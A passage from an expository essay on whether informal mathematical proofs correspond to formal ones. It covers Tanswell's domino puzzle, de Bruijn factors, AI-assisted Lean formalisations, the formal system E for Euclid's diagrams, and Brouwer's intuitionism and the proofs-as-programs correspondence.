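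Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, praises Avigad's account of practice but argues that it doesn't favour the formalisability thesis, because the same habits would keep proofs reliable whatever makes them correct. That seems right, since Avigad has removed an objection to the thesis but hasn't given a positive argument for it. Larvor accepts that there are compelling reasons to think every sound informal proof has a formal counterpart in principle, so the dispute is over whether "correct" means having one.

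Jody Azzouni tried to use formal proofs to explain why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. In 2004 he proposed that an informal proof indicates that a formal proof exists, without being a shortened version of it. But hardly any of these formal proofs have been written, so they can't have influenced anybody. Larvor quotes Azzouni's 2009 admission that this view had led to the idea that readers are unconsciously sensitive to "a background of nonexistent formal derivations". Azzouni then turned to packages of inferences that people learn for particular topics. These resemble Hamami's rules, except that Azzouni doesn't require them to be formally describable.

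### Three claims under one name

Supporters and critics of the thesis often talk past each other because they have different claims in mind. There are at least three:

- **Existence:** if an informal proof is sound, there is some formal proof of its theorem.
- **Conversion:** a skilled person can turn the informal proof into a formal one that follows its reasoning, perhaps in several ways.
- **Containment:** the informal proof already determines its formal counterpart, and translation only brings it out.

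DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, show how little we learn about any particular argument from the existence claim. They consider a common but faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, multiply together all the whole numbers up to N, and add 1. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so the result is supposed to be a prime larger than N. That does not follow in general. With N = 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct conclusion is only that some prime larger than N divides the result.

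Lean can prove that there is no largest prime, but that does not make the faulty argument sound. DeDeo and Duede conclude that a formal proof vindicates a particular informal proof only if it proves the same theorem and preserves how the informal steps depend on each other. The existence claim requires only that the theorem have some formal proof.

In *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, Aberdein (2019) accepts that every sound informal proof has a formal counterpart, but treats the two as very different. On this view, a proof is something people do to convince a mathematical audience, whereas a formal proof is a mathematical object, and someone can know one without knowing the other.

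### One chessboard, several formal proofs

The containment claim runs into trouble even with very easy proofs. *Proof and Prejudice* (Tanswell, 2012) works through the well-known puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. They can't. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so after 30 dominoes the two remaining squares have the same colour and can't be adjacent.

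To formalise this, Tanswell numbered the rows and columns from 0 to 7 and defined a square as black if its two numbers have an even sum. The missing corners, (0, 7) and (7, 0), are then both white. The formal proof also has to show that a full board has equally many squares of each colour, which most readers accept without thinking. Tanswell first paired each black square with a neighbour in the same row, on the right in even-numbered rows and on the left in odd-numbered ones. The later version pairs each black square with the one on its right, or with the white square at the start of the row if the black square is at the end. One could also count the squares of each colour. The original solution doesn't specify which method to use.

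The ending changed as well. The original argument lays down 30 dominoes and looks at the two squares left over, whereas Tanswell showed that a complete covering would match every black square with a different white one, which is impossible if there are more black squares. Tanswell wrote the proof for Naproche, a system whose language resembles ordinary mathematical prose, but relied on features the system did not yet have, so no computer checked the proof. Somebody had already formalised the same puzzle in Mizar, another proof assistant.

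In a later paper, Tanswell turned this into a general objection. If a formal proof is what makes an informal one correct, which formal proof makes it correct, and what prevents the informal proof from also corresponding to an incorrect formal proof? Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, similarly asks which formalisation is the correct one.

Hamami replies that the relevant formal proofs are the ones that routine translation produces, and that a properly judged proof never translates into an incorrect one. Avigad regards the number of formal counterparts as an advantage, because having many routes from an informal proof to a formal one gives a reader more reason to expect that at least one of them works. Both replies support the conversion claim, which Tanswell also accepts. Neither supports containment, because the text of the puzzle's solution doesn't determine how the squares pair off.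 If the reader's training determines it, the informal proof doesn't contain the formal one by itself.

### Inferences that use the subject matter

Another objection is that real proofs contain steps whose validity depends on their subject matter. Brendan Larvor's example, which Hamami discusses, comes from Euclid: if a number greater than 1 divides n, it can't divide n + 1. Since 3 divides 12, it doesn't divide 13. This inference depends on what division is, because replacing "divides" with "is less than" gives an inference of the same outward form that fails, since 3 is less than both 12 and 13.

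Hamami replies that a rule can have a restricted scope. "X is greater than 1 and divides Y, so X does not divide Y + 1" is a good rule for whole numbers, and it can be proved, because a number that divided both Y and Y + 1 would also divide their difference, which is 1. The formal version includes knowledge about the subject as explicit definitions and lemmas, and the remaining steps depend only on form.

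This reply works whenever someone can state the knowledge that a step relies on. Steps that people read off pictures are more difficult. Avigad points to the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a loop in the plane that doesn't cross itself has an inside and an outside. Most people find it obvious, but mathematicians still wanted a proof, and Thomas Hales published a formal one in 2007. Yehuda Rav, a leading critic of the thesis, thinks that translating a proof into a formal one loses what is valuable in it, even when the translation succeeds. His objection is more about understanding than about whether formal proofs exist.

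Weir (2015), in *Informal Proof, Formal Proof, Formalism*, doubts that every sound informal proof has a formal counterpart, at least if formal proofs have to be finite. Logicians have also studied infinite proofs. One rule used in them, the omega rule, lets us conclude that every whole number has a property after proving it separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Weir thinks that requiring proofs to be finite is unjustified, and that dropping the requirement protects formalism, his view that mathematics doesn't describe a realm of abstract objects. But a computer can check an infinite proof only if someone gives it a finite description, so the claim that matters for proof assistants is still the one about finite proofs, which Weir doubts.

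Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, allow that sound informal proofs can generally be made formal but think that this doesn't explain why the proofs are good. Logicians designed formal systems to match the way mathematicians already reasoned, and adjusted them until they did, so the match shows only that the logicians succeeded.

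This is a plausible account of how formal systems began, but it doesn't make their success trivial. Ernst Zermelo published his axioms for set theory in 1908, and mathematicians have since proved many theorems that nobody had in mind when choosing the axioms. These proofs also fit the axioms, which is evidence that the logicians captured something general. The evidence is weakened by the fact that later mathematicians learned to write proofs in a tradition the axioms had helped to shape.

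### Formalisation before 2026

Tanswell points out that we can test the conversion claim proof by proof. A correct proof that nobody can formalise would clearly refute it, but such a proof would be hard to recognise, because a failed attempt might mean only that the library lacks some background theory or that the formaliser gave up too early. Avigad adds that when formalisation exposes a gap, people count it as a mistake in the original, not as a sign that the original was correct but impossible to formalise. This convention makes the claim harder to refute, but it is reasonable as long as mathematicians agree, by their ordinary standards, that the gap was a mistake.

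The four-colour theorem was an early test. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer search through a large number of cases, which left many readers uneasy. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in the Coq proof assistant in 2005. Avigad notes that Gonthier found it useful to describe flat maps using combinatorial structures called hypermaps, which Hales later used in work on the Kepler conjecture.

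The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculations. According to Avigad's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, more than four years passed before the referees began work in earnest, and they warned that they couldn't vouch for the code. Hales responded by starting a project to formalise the whole proof, including the calculations. A large team finished it in 2014, after more than a decade. The proof survived, but the version they formalised included one major correction and fixes to hundreds of small errors.

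Later projects went faster. In December 2021 Thomas Bloom announced a proof that any set of whole numbers with positive density (roughly, one that contains a fixed share of all numbers) has a finite subset whose reciprocals add up to 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 do. Bloom and Bhavik Mehta formalised it in Lean within a few months, while a journal was still reviewing the paper. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised recent research by Peter Scholze, finished in 2022.

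Formalising the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture took only three weeks. The conjecture concerns collections of strings of 0s and 1s, which are added position by position, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Suppose that adding the members of a collection in pairs gives at most K times as many strings as the collection contains. The conjecture states that the collection can then be covered by shifted copies of a subgroup, a highly regular collection, that is no larger than the original. The number of copies needed grows no faster than a fixed power of K. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved this in November 2023, and Tao led a group that finished formalising the proof in Lean in early December.

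Much of the gain in speed came from libraries. Hales's team had to formalise a lot of background mathematics, whereas by 2023 Lean's library covered most of an undergraduate degree and some graduate material. The organisation of the work also helped. Participants in large Lean projects often write a blueprint, an outline in ordinary mathematical language with links to the formal statements. A diagram shows which results depend on which, and colours mark those that are ready to formalise and those that are finished. People who have never met can then each take a lemma, and Lean checks that the pieces fit.

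A blueprint is usually much more detailed than the published proof. Its authors split lemmas, add hypotheses and choose definitions that suit the library. DeDeo and Duede warn that a formal proof can depart from its source because formalisers inherit library definitions that other people chose for other purposes. The three-week project is therefore good evidence that skilled people can convert a proof. It also shows that conversion involves many choices the original authors never made.

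### How much longer is the formal version?

The de Bruijn factor, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of its informal source. Researchers usually compare the lengths of the typed files. Tanswell cites a survey by Freek Wiedijk in which the formal texts were about four times as long as the informal ones, and the highest factor was 8.8.

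The factor depends heavily on how much work the software does. The Lean proof in the first section that odd numbers have odd squares is about 180 characters long, including its definition of "odd". The informal argument is about 200 characters, so the factor is slightly below 1. The Lean proof is this short because the tactic `ring` handles all the algebra and the library already contains the facts it uses. The complete proof that the tactics build for the kernel is far longer than the text a person types.

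DeDeo and Duede count statements instead of characters for two recent projects. The informal proof of the Freiman–Ruzsa result is about 13,000 words long. It has 17 labelled results, 67 numbered formulas, and 15 to 20 definitions in prose, about 100 items in all. The Lean repository has at least 910 declarations (named definitions and results in the code), about nine times as many. It also contains some related results, so the comparison slightly overstates how many declarations the original theorem needs.

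Their other case is Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. The paper has 12 labelled results, 65 numbered formulas and around 20 prose definitions. The unfinished Lean version, written by people, had about 1,362 declarations, or 14 times as many as the paper's results, formulas and definitions combined. These ratios suggest that a modern formal proof still contains roughly ten times as many explicit claims as a research paper, though they are not de Bruijn factors, since one declaration can be a single line or several pages.

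Another objection to the thesis, from Pelc's *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2009), is that for many theorems we can't establish any link between the proof and a hypothetical formal one. This is because the formal proof might be too long for any physical device to check, even one that used every particle in the universe. Pelc's main example was Fermat's Last Theorem.

In response, Tanswell estimated the length of a formal version of Andrew Wiles's paper, which has about 250,000 characters. Allowing ten times that for the typed source file and multiplying by 8.8 for the translation into a formal proof gives about 22 million characters, far below Pelc's limit. This estimate is too low, because Wiles relied on large theories that a formal proof must also include, but even a proof a million times longer would fall far short of the limit. The objection would succeed only if proofs grew explosively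 in translation, and experience with proof assistants gives no sign of that.

### What changed in 2026

Formal proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, because AI systems began to write them. In late February, tools from the company Math, Inc. unexpectedly completed the formalisation of Viazovska's theorem. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and a Lean proof of the counterexample followed in June. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by another model on 6 October. According to the Xena Project, Kevin Buzzard's blog about formalisation, about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code.

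A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, appeared in November. It is 17 million lines long, more than 250 times as long as Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. Even at ten characters a line, it would be nearly eight times as long as Tanswell's estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians disagree about whether a text like that should count as a proof, but it is still a further answer to Pelc, because a computer has checked it.

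Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, began formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 2024. The first goal was to derive the theorem from results known by the end of the 1980s, leaving their formal proofs for later. This shows how much a short informal step can leave out. When Wiles cites a theorem from the 1970s, a reader who trusts the literature can move on, but a complete formal proof must include a proof of that theorem too.

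All these cases support the existence claim. Formalisers have formalised proofs from many areas of mathematics, including some written long before Lean existed and new ones by AI systems. They have often had to repair the original, but no one has produced a proof that mathematicians accept as correct and that cannot in principle be formalised. The claim goes beyond this evidence because it covers every sound proof, including ones that use methods nobody has thought of yet.

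Projects in which people worked from an informal proof give the conversion claim good support. The Freiman–Ruzsa team followed a blueprint of a particular argument, so we know where its formal steps came from. The evidence from AI systems is harder to interpret, because a system that is free to search for any formal proof may find one that has little to do with the informal argument, and the kernel will still accept it. DeDeo and Duede treat a formal proof's history as one of the main reasons to believe that it matches its source, alongside similarities in structure and the ability of each version to explain the other. When an AI system produces both versions and the formal one compiles, we know that the theorem is true as formally stated, but somebody still has to compare the two to learn whether the informal argument is also sound.

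The containment claim has the least support. Gonthier needed hypermaps, Hales's team had to correct the proof it was formalising, and Tanswell had choices to make even with the chessboard puzzle. An informal proof gives a skilled reader enough to construct a formal one, much as a good recipe is enough for someone who already knows how to cook.

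## How reasoning from Euclid's diagrams was turned into rules

Proofs that rely on pictures seem hard to formalise because readers accept some of the steps just by looking. The best-studied examples are in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook from about 300 BC that mathematicians treated as a model of careful proof for two thousand years. Logicians have now written down rules for reading its diagrams, so we can study how one kind of obviousness, seeing something in a picture, is formalised.

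### Two circles that seem bound to cross

Euclid's first proposition (I.1) shows how to build an equilateral triangle on a segment AB. Euclid draws the circle around A that passes through B, and the circle around B that passes through A. He then joins C, a point where the circles cross, to A and B. AC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around A, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around B, so all three sides are equal.

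Anyone who draws the circles will see that they cross, but Euclid gives no reason why they must, and none of his five postulates provides one. The first three let us join two points, extend a segment, and draw a circle with any centre and radius. The fourth is that all right angles are equal, and the fifth gives a condition on angles under which two lines will meet if extended far enough.

In *On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid's Elements book I*, Błaszczyk and Petiurenko (2022) examine the same circles on a plane that contains only points with rational coordinates (whole numbers or fractions). Put A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0). A point on both circles satisfies x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1, so x = 1/2 and y² = 3/4. No fraction has 3/4 as its square, because √3 is irrational, so the circles pass through each other without sharing a point. Euclid's postulates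 all hold on this plane, and a drawing of the circles looks the same. The postulates therefore can't imply that C exists.

### Hilbert's repair

In the late nineteenth century, geometers repaired such gaps by adding axioms and no longer accepting the diagram as evidence. One axiom, which Hilbert took from Pasch, states that a line that enters a triangle through one side must leave through another side or the opposite corner. Euclid's readers had seen this in the diagram. Leibniz had taken the same view as the later geometers two centuries earlier, when he wrote that a geometrical proof rests on general propositions, which "would sustain it though the figure were not there".

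Hilbert's axioms made geometry rigorous, but proofs from them don't look much like Euclid's. Euclid uses the equilateral triangle from Proposition I.1 to copy a segment from one place to another, whereas Hilbert assumes as an axiom that we can copy segments. I.1 can fail without Hilbert's axioms about parallels and continuity (continuity rules out gaps like those in the rational plane). Błaszczyk and Petiurenko conclude that we can't simply use Hilbert's axioms as the foundation for Euclid's arguments.

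Avigad, Dean and Mumma argue in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008) that Hilbert's repair also leaves a historical fact unexplained. Mathematicians in many cultures read and wrote proofs like Euclid's for over two thousand years with little trouble. If these proofs had gaps that readers had to fill with their own intuition, we would expect readers to have disagreed about which proofs were correct. So mathematicians were probably following shared, unwritten rules for using diagrams.

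### What we may read off a drawing

The philosopher Kenneth Manders identified the main rule in *The Euclidean Diagram* (2008). He calls a feature of a diagram co-exact if it survives small distortions of the drawing. Examples are one region lying inside another, a point lying between two others, and two circles crossing. A feature is exact if almost any distortion destroys it, as with equal lengths, parallel lines and the straightness of a line. Euclid reads co-exact features off the diagram, but he accepts an exact claim only if it follows from earlier statements in the text. In I.1, he takes the crossing point from the drawing but uses the radii to prove that the sides are equal.

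A well-known puzzle shows why it is unsafe to read exact features off a diagram. We can cut an 8 × 8 square into four pieces that seem to fill a 5 × 13 rectangle, although the square's area is 64 and the rectangle's is 65. The pieces don't quite meet along the rectangle's diagonal, and they leave a long, thin gap with an area of 1. The early diagrams of the *Elements* may have discouraged such mistakes. The historian Ken Saito found that they often show a rectangle or a square where the theorem is about any parallelogram, so a reader who trusted the angles in the drawing would soon go wrong.

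Co-exact features need some care too. Suppose we draw the line through two points a and b, choose c on one side of it and d on the other, and join c to d, crossing the line at e. Any drawing will show e between c and d, where it must be. The drawing may also show e between a and b, but a different choice of c and d could have put e beyond b. To know which feature we can rely on, we have to know how we made the drawing. Avigad and colleagues tried this exercise on friends and relatives who weren't mathematicians, and the right answers were by no means clear to them. This informal test suggests that people partly learn what to see in a diagram.

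Błaszczyk and Petiurenko object that Manders's distinction can't settle whether the circles in I.1 meet, because the same drawing represents circles that meet on one plane and don't meet on another. They are right that distorting a drawing can't show whether the plane has gaps. Euclid's readers assumed it had none, so a formal system has to include that assumption in its rules.

### A diagram without a drawing

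Avigad, Dean and Mumma call their formal system E. Earlier systems had treated diagrams as objects inside the proof. In Nathaniel Miller's, each construction step requires the prover to consider every arrangement that could result, and the number of cases can explode. Mumma's own earlier system works with a single diagram, but lets the prover use only those features that the construction guarantees. E goes further and drops the picture altogether. Its "diagram" is the list of co-exact facts that the construction guarantees, such as "a is inside the circle α". E has four main kinds of rules:

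- **Construction rules** introduce new points, lines and circles, provided that certain conditions hold. For example, we may draw the line through a and b if they are different points.
- **Diagram rules** derive co-exact facts from other co-exact facts. For example, when b lies somewhere between a and c, every point between a and b must also lie between a and c.
- **Metric rules** let us add and compare lengths, angles and areas.
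- **Transfer rules** connect co-exact facts with measurements. If b is between a and c, then the lengths ab and bc add up to ac.

There are also two special rules for the proofs in which Euclid imagines placing one triangle on top of another.

Here is I.1 in E. Each line needs only the lines above it and the rule on the right.

| Step | What permits it |
|---|---|
| Let a and b be different points. | This is given. |
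| Let α be the circle with centre a through b. | Construction rule, since a ≠ b |
| Let β be the circle with centre b through a. | Construction rule, since a ≠ b |
| α and β intersect. | Diagram rule for circles |
| Let c be a point on both circles. | Construction rule, since α and β intersect |
| ab = ac | Transfer rule: points on a circle are equally far from its centre |
| ba = bc | The same transfer rule |
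| ab = bc = ca | Metric rules |

The fourth line fills the gap in Euclid's proof. By the diagram rule, two circles α and β intersect if one point is on α and inside β while another is inside α and on β. Here b is on α and inside β, because it is the centre of β, and a is on β and inside α, because it is the centre of α. The rule is false on the rational plane, so it is an assumption, which Euclid's readers made by looking at the diagram. A proof in E may omit the fourth line, as Euclid does, because proofs in E can use such facts without writing them down.

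E therefore needs an exact account of which facts a reader can take for granted. Avigad and colleagues let the prover chain diagram rules and also use them backwards, so that if a rule's conclusion is false and all but one of its conditions hold, the remaining condition must be false. If a conclusion depends on considering separately what happens when a point is on a line and when it isn't, the prover must write out both cases, as Euclid usually does. This restriction lets a program find the unstated facts in a time that grows like a fixed power of the size of the diagram. Allowing hidden cases would make the general problem NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

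Because this proposal about obviousness is precise, we can compare it with what Euclid did. He proves that a chord of a circle lies inside the circle (III.2), although it looks too obvious to need a proof. In E it also needs a proof, one that uses lengths. But when Euclid bisects an angle (I.9), he assumes that a newly constructed point falls inside the angle, whereas in E one has to prove that it can't fall anywhere else. Proclus, who wrote a commentary on Euclid in the fifth century, had supplied some of the missing cases.

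### Complete for ruler and compass

Avigad, Dean and Mumma proved that E is sound and complete for ruler-and-compass geometry. E proves a statement it can express exactly when that statement is true on every plane whose coordinates come from a number system in which every positive number has a square root. The rational plane isn't one of these, because 3 has no rational square root. On the ordinary plane, every 60° angle can be divided into three equal parts, but E doesn't prove that the dividing lines exist, because a ruler and compass can't construct them in general.

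The proof of completeness translates E into axioms by the logician Alfred Tarski, which were already known to be complete for these constructions. It doesn't cover statements about areas, though Avigad and colleagues are confident that their method extends to them. Completeness shows that E has the right theorems, but many different systems could prove the same theorems, so the evidence that E's steps are Euclid's comes from comparing the proofs line by line.

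### Computers that check Euclid

Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk (2017), in *Proof-checking Euclid*, checked all of Book I by computer. They followed Euclid but added an axiom that two circles share a point if one has a point inside the other and a point outside it. In 2024 Logan Murphy and colleagues implemented E in Lean and used it to formalise Book I, with automatic solvers for the diagram steps.

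In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), Mao, Zhong and colleagues extended this work to Books II and III with a system called Pistis. It starts from a theorem already stated in Lean and an English translation of Euclid's proof. An AI model splits the proof into sentences that each make one claim and translates them into Lean. A human or AI reviewer checks these translations, and the model then proves the claims in Euclid's order.

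Pistis has produced Lean proofs of 92 of the 99 propositions in the first three books. The other seven, all in Book III, need notions that the Lean version of E lacks, such as the length of an arc. Lean checks the new proofs of Book I in 13.3 minutes. The 2024 versions took more than seven hours, and seven of them each failed to finish within an hour. Fourteen people who knew Lean compared a sample of the two sets from Book I, without knowing which was which. They gave the Pistis proofs an average of 4.52 out of 5 for following Euclid's steps, against 3.68 for the older ones.

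That comparison matters because Lean accepts any valid proof of a theorem. For example, Proposition I.6 states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid argues by contradiction, cutting a piece off the supposedly longer side, but one can also prove it by flipping the triangle onto itself. Mao and colleagues consider it impossible to match Euclid's text perfectly, because his proofs have gaps that a formal proof must fill. They marked 52 gaps, two of which are wrong references in the translation. In III.35, about two chords that cross inside a circle, Euclid covers the cases where both chords pass through the centre and where neither does, but omits the case where only one does. What counts as a gap is partly subjective, so 52 is only a rough measure of Euclid's rigour.

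Most formal geometry in Lean uses algebra rather than rules for diagrams. Lean's main library takes this approach and gives little support for reasoning from diagrams, as *LeanGeo* (2025) notes. *Euclean* (2026) translated 177,597 geometry problems into Lean by describing points as pairs of real numbers. If the segment in I.1 runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0), we can then prove that the two circles meet by giving the point (1/2, √3/2), without using a diagram.

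Neither approach deals with looking at a drawing, because a person or program must first describe the figure in words or symbols. *HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by asking six low-cost AI models to redraw 2,507 printed mathematical diagrams as code. The best model reproduced about three fifths of the facts a reader would take from the figures, and all six did worse on exact relations than on co-exact ones. However, most of the losses came from code that produced no drawing, so the scores partly measure programming.

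### When is a picture proof rigorous?

Larvor, in *From Euclidean Geometry to knots and nets*, draws on Manders's work to propose three conditions under which a proof that relies on diagrams can be rigorous:

- It is easy to draw a diagram that shares the structure of the mathematical object or indicates it in some other way.
- The information that the reader takes from the diagram doesn't depend on measurements.
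- Mathematicians can relate the inferences systematically to other ways of proving things.

Euclid's first four books meet all three conditions. The puzzle about the 8 × 8 square fails the second, since it relies on edges lining up exactly. Knot diagrams are more promising because they show which strand passes over the other at each crossing, and we can still read this from a careless sketch. Larvor doesn't claim that the conditions guarantee a valid proof, or that the list is complete.

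Larvor rejects the formalisability thesis and thinks that formal logic distorts Euclid's proofs, because drawing is part of the reasoning. As a test, Avigad and colleagues suggest covering the diagrams and reading only the text. Readers can redraw nearly everything from the words, so the drawing adds little information, but they will probably imagine it to follow the proof. Larvor is right that people relied on these proofs without knowing any formal version of them, but the formal system E gives an independent reason to think they were mostly justified in doing so. E's translation into Tarski's axioms is also a good example of Larvor's third condition.

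### Thinking of the circles

E specifies which inferences Euclid's practice allowed from a diagram. Avigad and colleagues don't try to explain why people find those inferences immediate, or how anyone thinks of a construction. Given a list of construction steps followed by "Q.E.D.", a program could in principle decide whether the conclusion follows, although the simplest method would take far too long on complicated diagrams.

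Finding a construction requires a sense of which steps will help, but Pistis doesn't have to find one because Euclid's text already contains it. To find the midpoint of a segment (I.10), for example, Euclid builds an equilateral triangle on the segment and bisects the opposite angle. The rules of E permit these steps, but they also permit many other circles and lines that wouldn't help.

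## Brouwer's view that mathematics is mental construction

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer (1881–1966) held that mathematics consists of constructions that a person carries out in thought. In his view, words, formulas and diagrams only help people remember those constructions or prompt similar ones in somebody else. He began to set out this philosophy, intuitionism, in his 1907 dissertation. Larvor and the designers of the formal system E disagree about whether the drawing is part of Euclid's proof, but both look for the proof on the page, whereas Brouwer thought a proof exists only in the mind. If he was right, even a perfect formal system would only be a record of mathematics.

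### Counting without words

Brouwer used "intuition" to mean the awareness of time passing, which is more basic than the judgements discussed so far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* illustrates this with a clock. When we hear the second tick, we still remember the first, and can think of the two together. If we ignore everything about the ticks except that one came after the other, we are left with the bare form of one thing followed by another, which Brouwer called the "twoity". This is the number 2. Either of its parts gives the number 1, so we construct 2 before 1, and adding another unit to the twoity gives 3.

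Brouwer concluded that mathematics is "an essentially languageless activity of the mind". He held that a mathematical object exists only once it has been constructed, so he rejected Hilbert's idea that a consistency proof is enough to justify a theory. Logic comes after mathematics, because it studies the patterns that appear when people describe their constructions in words. A statement becomes true when somebody carries out the construction it calls for, so truth also depends on the subject. According to van Atten (2018), in *The Creating Subject, the Brouwer-Kripke Schema, and infinite proofs*, a subject who receives a proof from someone else must treat it as instructions for obtaining the evidence, and has the evidence only after following them.

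### A number that was not positive, negative or zero

The law of excluded middle is the principle that, for every statement A, either A or not A holds. Brouwer attacked it in a 1908 paper, retranslated by van Atten and Sundholm (2015). On his account of truth, asserting "A or not A" requires a proof of A or a refutation of it. Asserting the law for every A therefore amounts to claiming that people can solve every mathematical problem, which nobody has shown. The law is safe for finite collections, because we can check their members one by one, but we can't do that for infinite collections.

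In 1924 Brouwer gave an example that uses the decimals of π. A sequence starts −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, 1/16 and keeps halving in size and switching sign unless the digits 0123456789 appear in a row in π. If that run first starts at the kth decimal place, every term after the kth is the same as the kth. The sequence closes in on a number r, which we can calculate as accurately as we like. If the run never appears, r is 0. If it first starts at an even-numbered place, r is positive, and if at an odd-numbered place, r is negative.

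Most mathematicians would say that the number was already positive, negative or zero in 1924, though nobody knew which. Brouwer replied that asserting any one of these requires a construction that shows it, and nobody had one. He therefore refused to assert that every number is positive, negative or zero.

The run has since turned up, starting at decimal place 17,387,594,880. That number is even, so r is positive, although its decimal expansion begins with more than five billion zeros after the point. This doesn't damage Brouwer's argument, because any other unfinished search would work as well. One example is the search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, was still open in December 2026 according to Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

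Brouwer did not claim that the law of excluded middle fails for any particular statement. An intuitionist can decline to assert the law but can never produce a statement for which it fails. If someone refuted "A or not A" for a particular A, any proof of A would contradict the refutation, so A would be impossible. That is what "not A" means, so "A or not A" would follow, contradicting the refutation.

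### Heyting's logic

Intuitionism became easier to study when the Dutch mathematical society held a contest to formalise it. Arend Heyting, Brouwer's student, went through the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's formal system, and kept those an intuitionist could accept. He published the result in 1930, but warned that intuitionistic mathematics is a mental activity and that no system of formulas could be equivalent to it, because we can't reduce the possibilities of thought to finitely many rules set in advance. Brouwer was pleased with Heyting's project, though people often say he disliked it.

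Heyting also explained what the logical words mean to an intuitionist. In the form that later logicians gave to his explanation, each word corresponds to a kind of construction:

| Statement | What a proof of it consists of |
|---|---|
| A and B | a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | a proof of one of them, with a note of which one |
| if A then B | a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
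| not A | a method that turns any proof of A into a contradiction |
| for every x, B(x) | a method that turns any x into a proof of B(x) |
| there is an x with B(x) | a particular x and a proof of B(x) |

The second line explains why "A or not A" isn't automatic. Similarly, in Heyting's logic, whenever "A or B" is provable without assumptions, at least one of A and B is provable too. But the table doesn't define "method", and whether the table rules out excluded middle depends on how we understand that word. Heyting's own version was in terms of expectations and their fulfilment, so asserting that a number is a fraction means having found two whole numbers whose ratio it is.

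### Proofs as programs

A method that turns one thing into another is what programmers call a function, and logicians found that the resemblance is exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008) describes the correspondence, known as the Curry–Howard isomorphism after Haskell Curry and William Howard. Each proof in intuitionistic logic matches a program in a version of Church's lambda calculus. The statement that the proof establishes matches the program's type, which specifies what data goes in and what comes out. In Lean, the proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a one-line program:

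```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun p => ⟨p.2, p.1⟩
```

The function takes a pair p of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in reverse order. To check the proof, Lean only has to check that the function returns data of the right type. Running a program corresponds to removing detours from a proof. For example, applying `swap` to a pair that is already given is a detour, because the reversed pair can be written down directly. Running the program produces that shorter proof.

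The proof about odd squares from the first section works in the same way. It takes an odd number n, with a k for which n = 2k + 1, and returns 2k² + 2k. Given 7, which is 2 × 3 + 1, it returns 24, and 7² = 49 = 2 × 24 + 1.

To cover "for every" and "there is", the type of a program's output must be able to depend on the input. Per Martin-Löf developed a type theory of this kind from the 1970s, and Coq and Lean are based on related theories. The basic design of modern proof assistants therefore comes from Heyting's reading of logic, but most Lean users don't share Brouwer's conclusions. One of Lean's standard axioms is a strong axiom of choice, which implies excluded middle, so a Lean proof that something exists may give no way of finding it. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so only the existence of a proof matters, whereas Brouwer considered the construction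 itself to be the mathematics.

### Sequences that nobody can finish

Brouwer thought sequences generated by rules were not enough to make up the number line. From 1914 he also admitted choice sequences, whose terms the subject picks one at a time. Someone who has picked 7, 5, 12, 8 and 23 may pick 42 next. Only finitely many terms exist at any moment, and nothing fixes the rest unless the subject decides to follow a rule.

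Since nobody ever has a whole choice sequence, Brouwer argued that any method that assigns a number to every such sequence must do so after finitely many terms. This continuity principle contradicts ordinary mathematics. Suppose a method could determine, for every sequence of 0s and 1s, whether all its terms are 0. For the sequence 0, 0, 0 and so on, it must return "yes" after some number of terms, say 50. It would then also return "yes" for a sequence of fifty 0s followed by a 1, which is wrong. So an intuitionist can prove that it is not the case that every sequence either consists entirely of 0s or does not. This goes further than the example with π, because it proves that excluded middle fails as a general law about sequences.

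Brouwer's continuity principle is hard to doubt when the subject chooses the terms of a sequence freely. But somebody who generates 0, 0, 0 by a rule already knows every term, so a method applied to that sequence may use more information than the terms generated so far. Intuitionists have to argue separately that the principle still holds for such sequences.

### Axioms for an ideal mathematician

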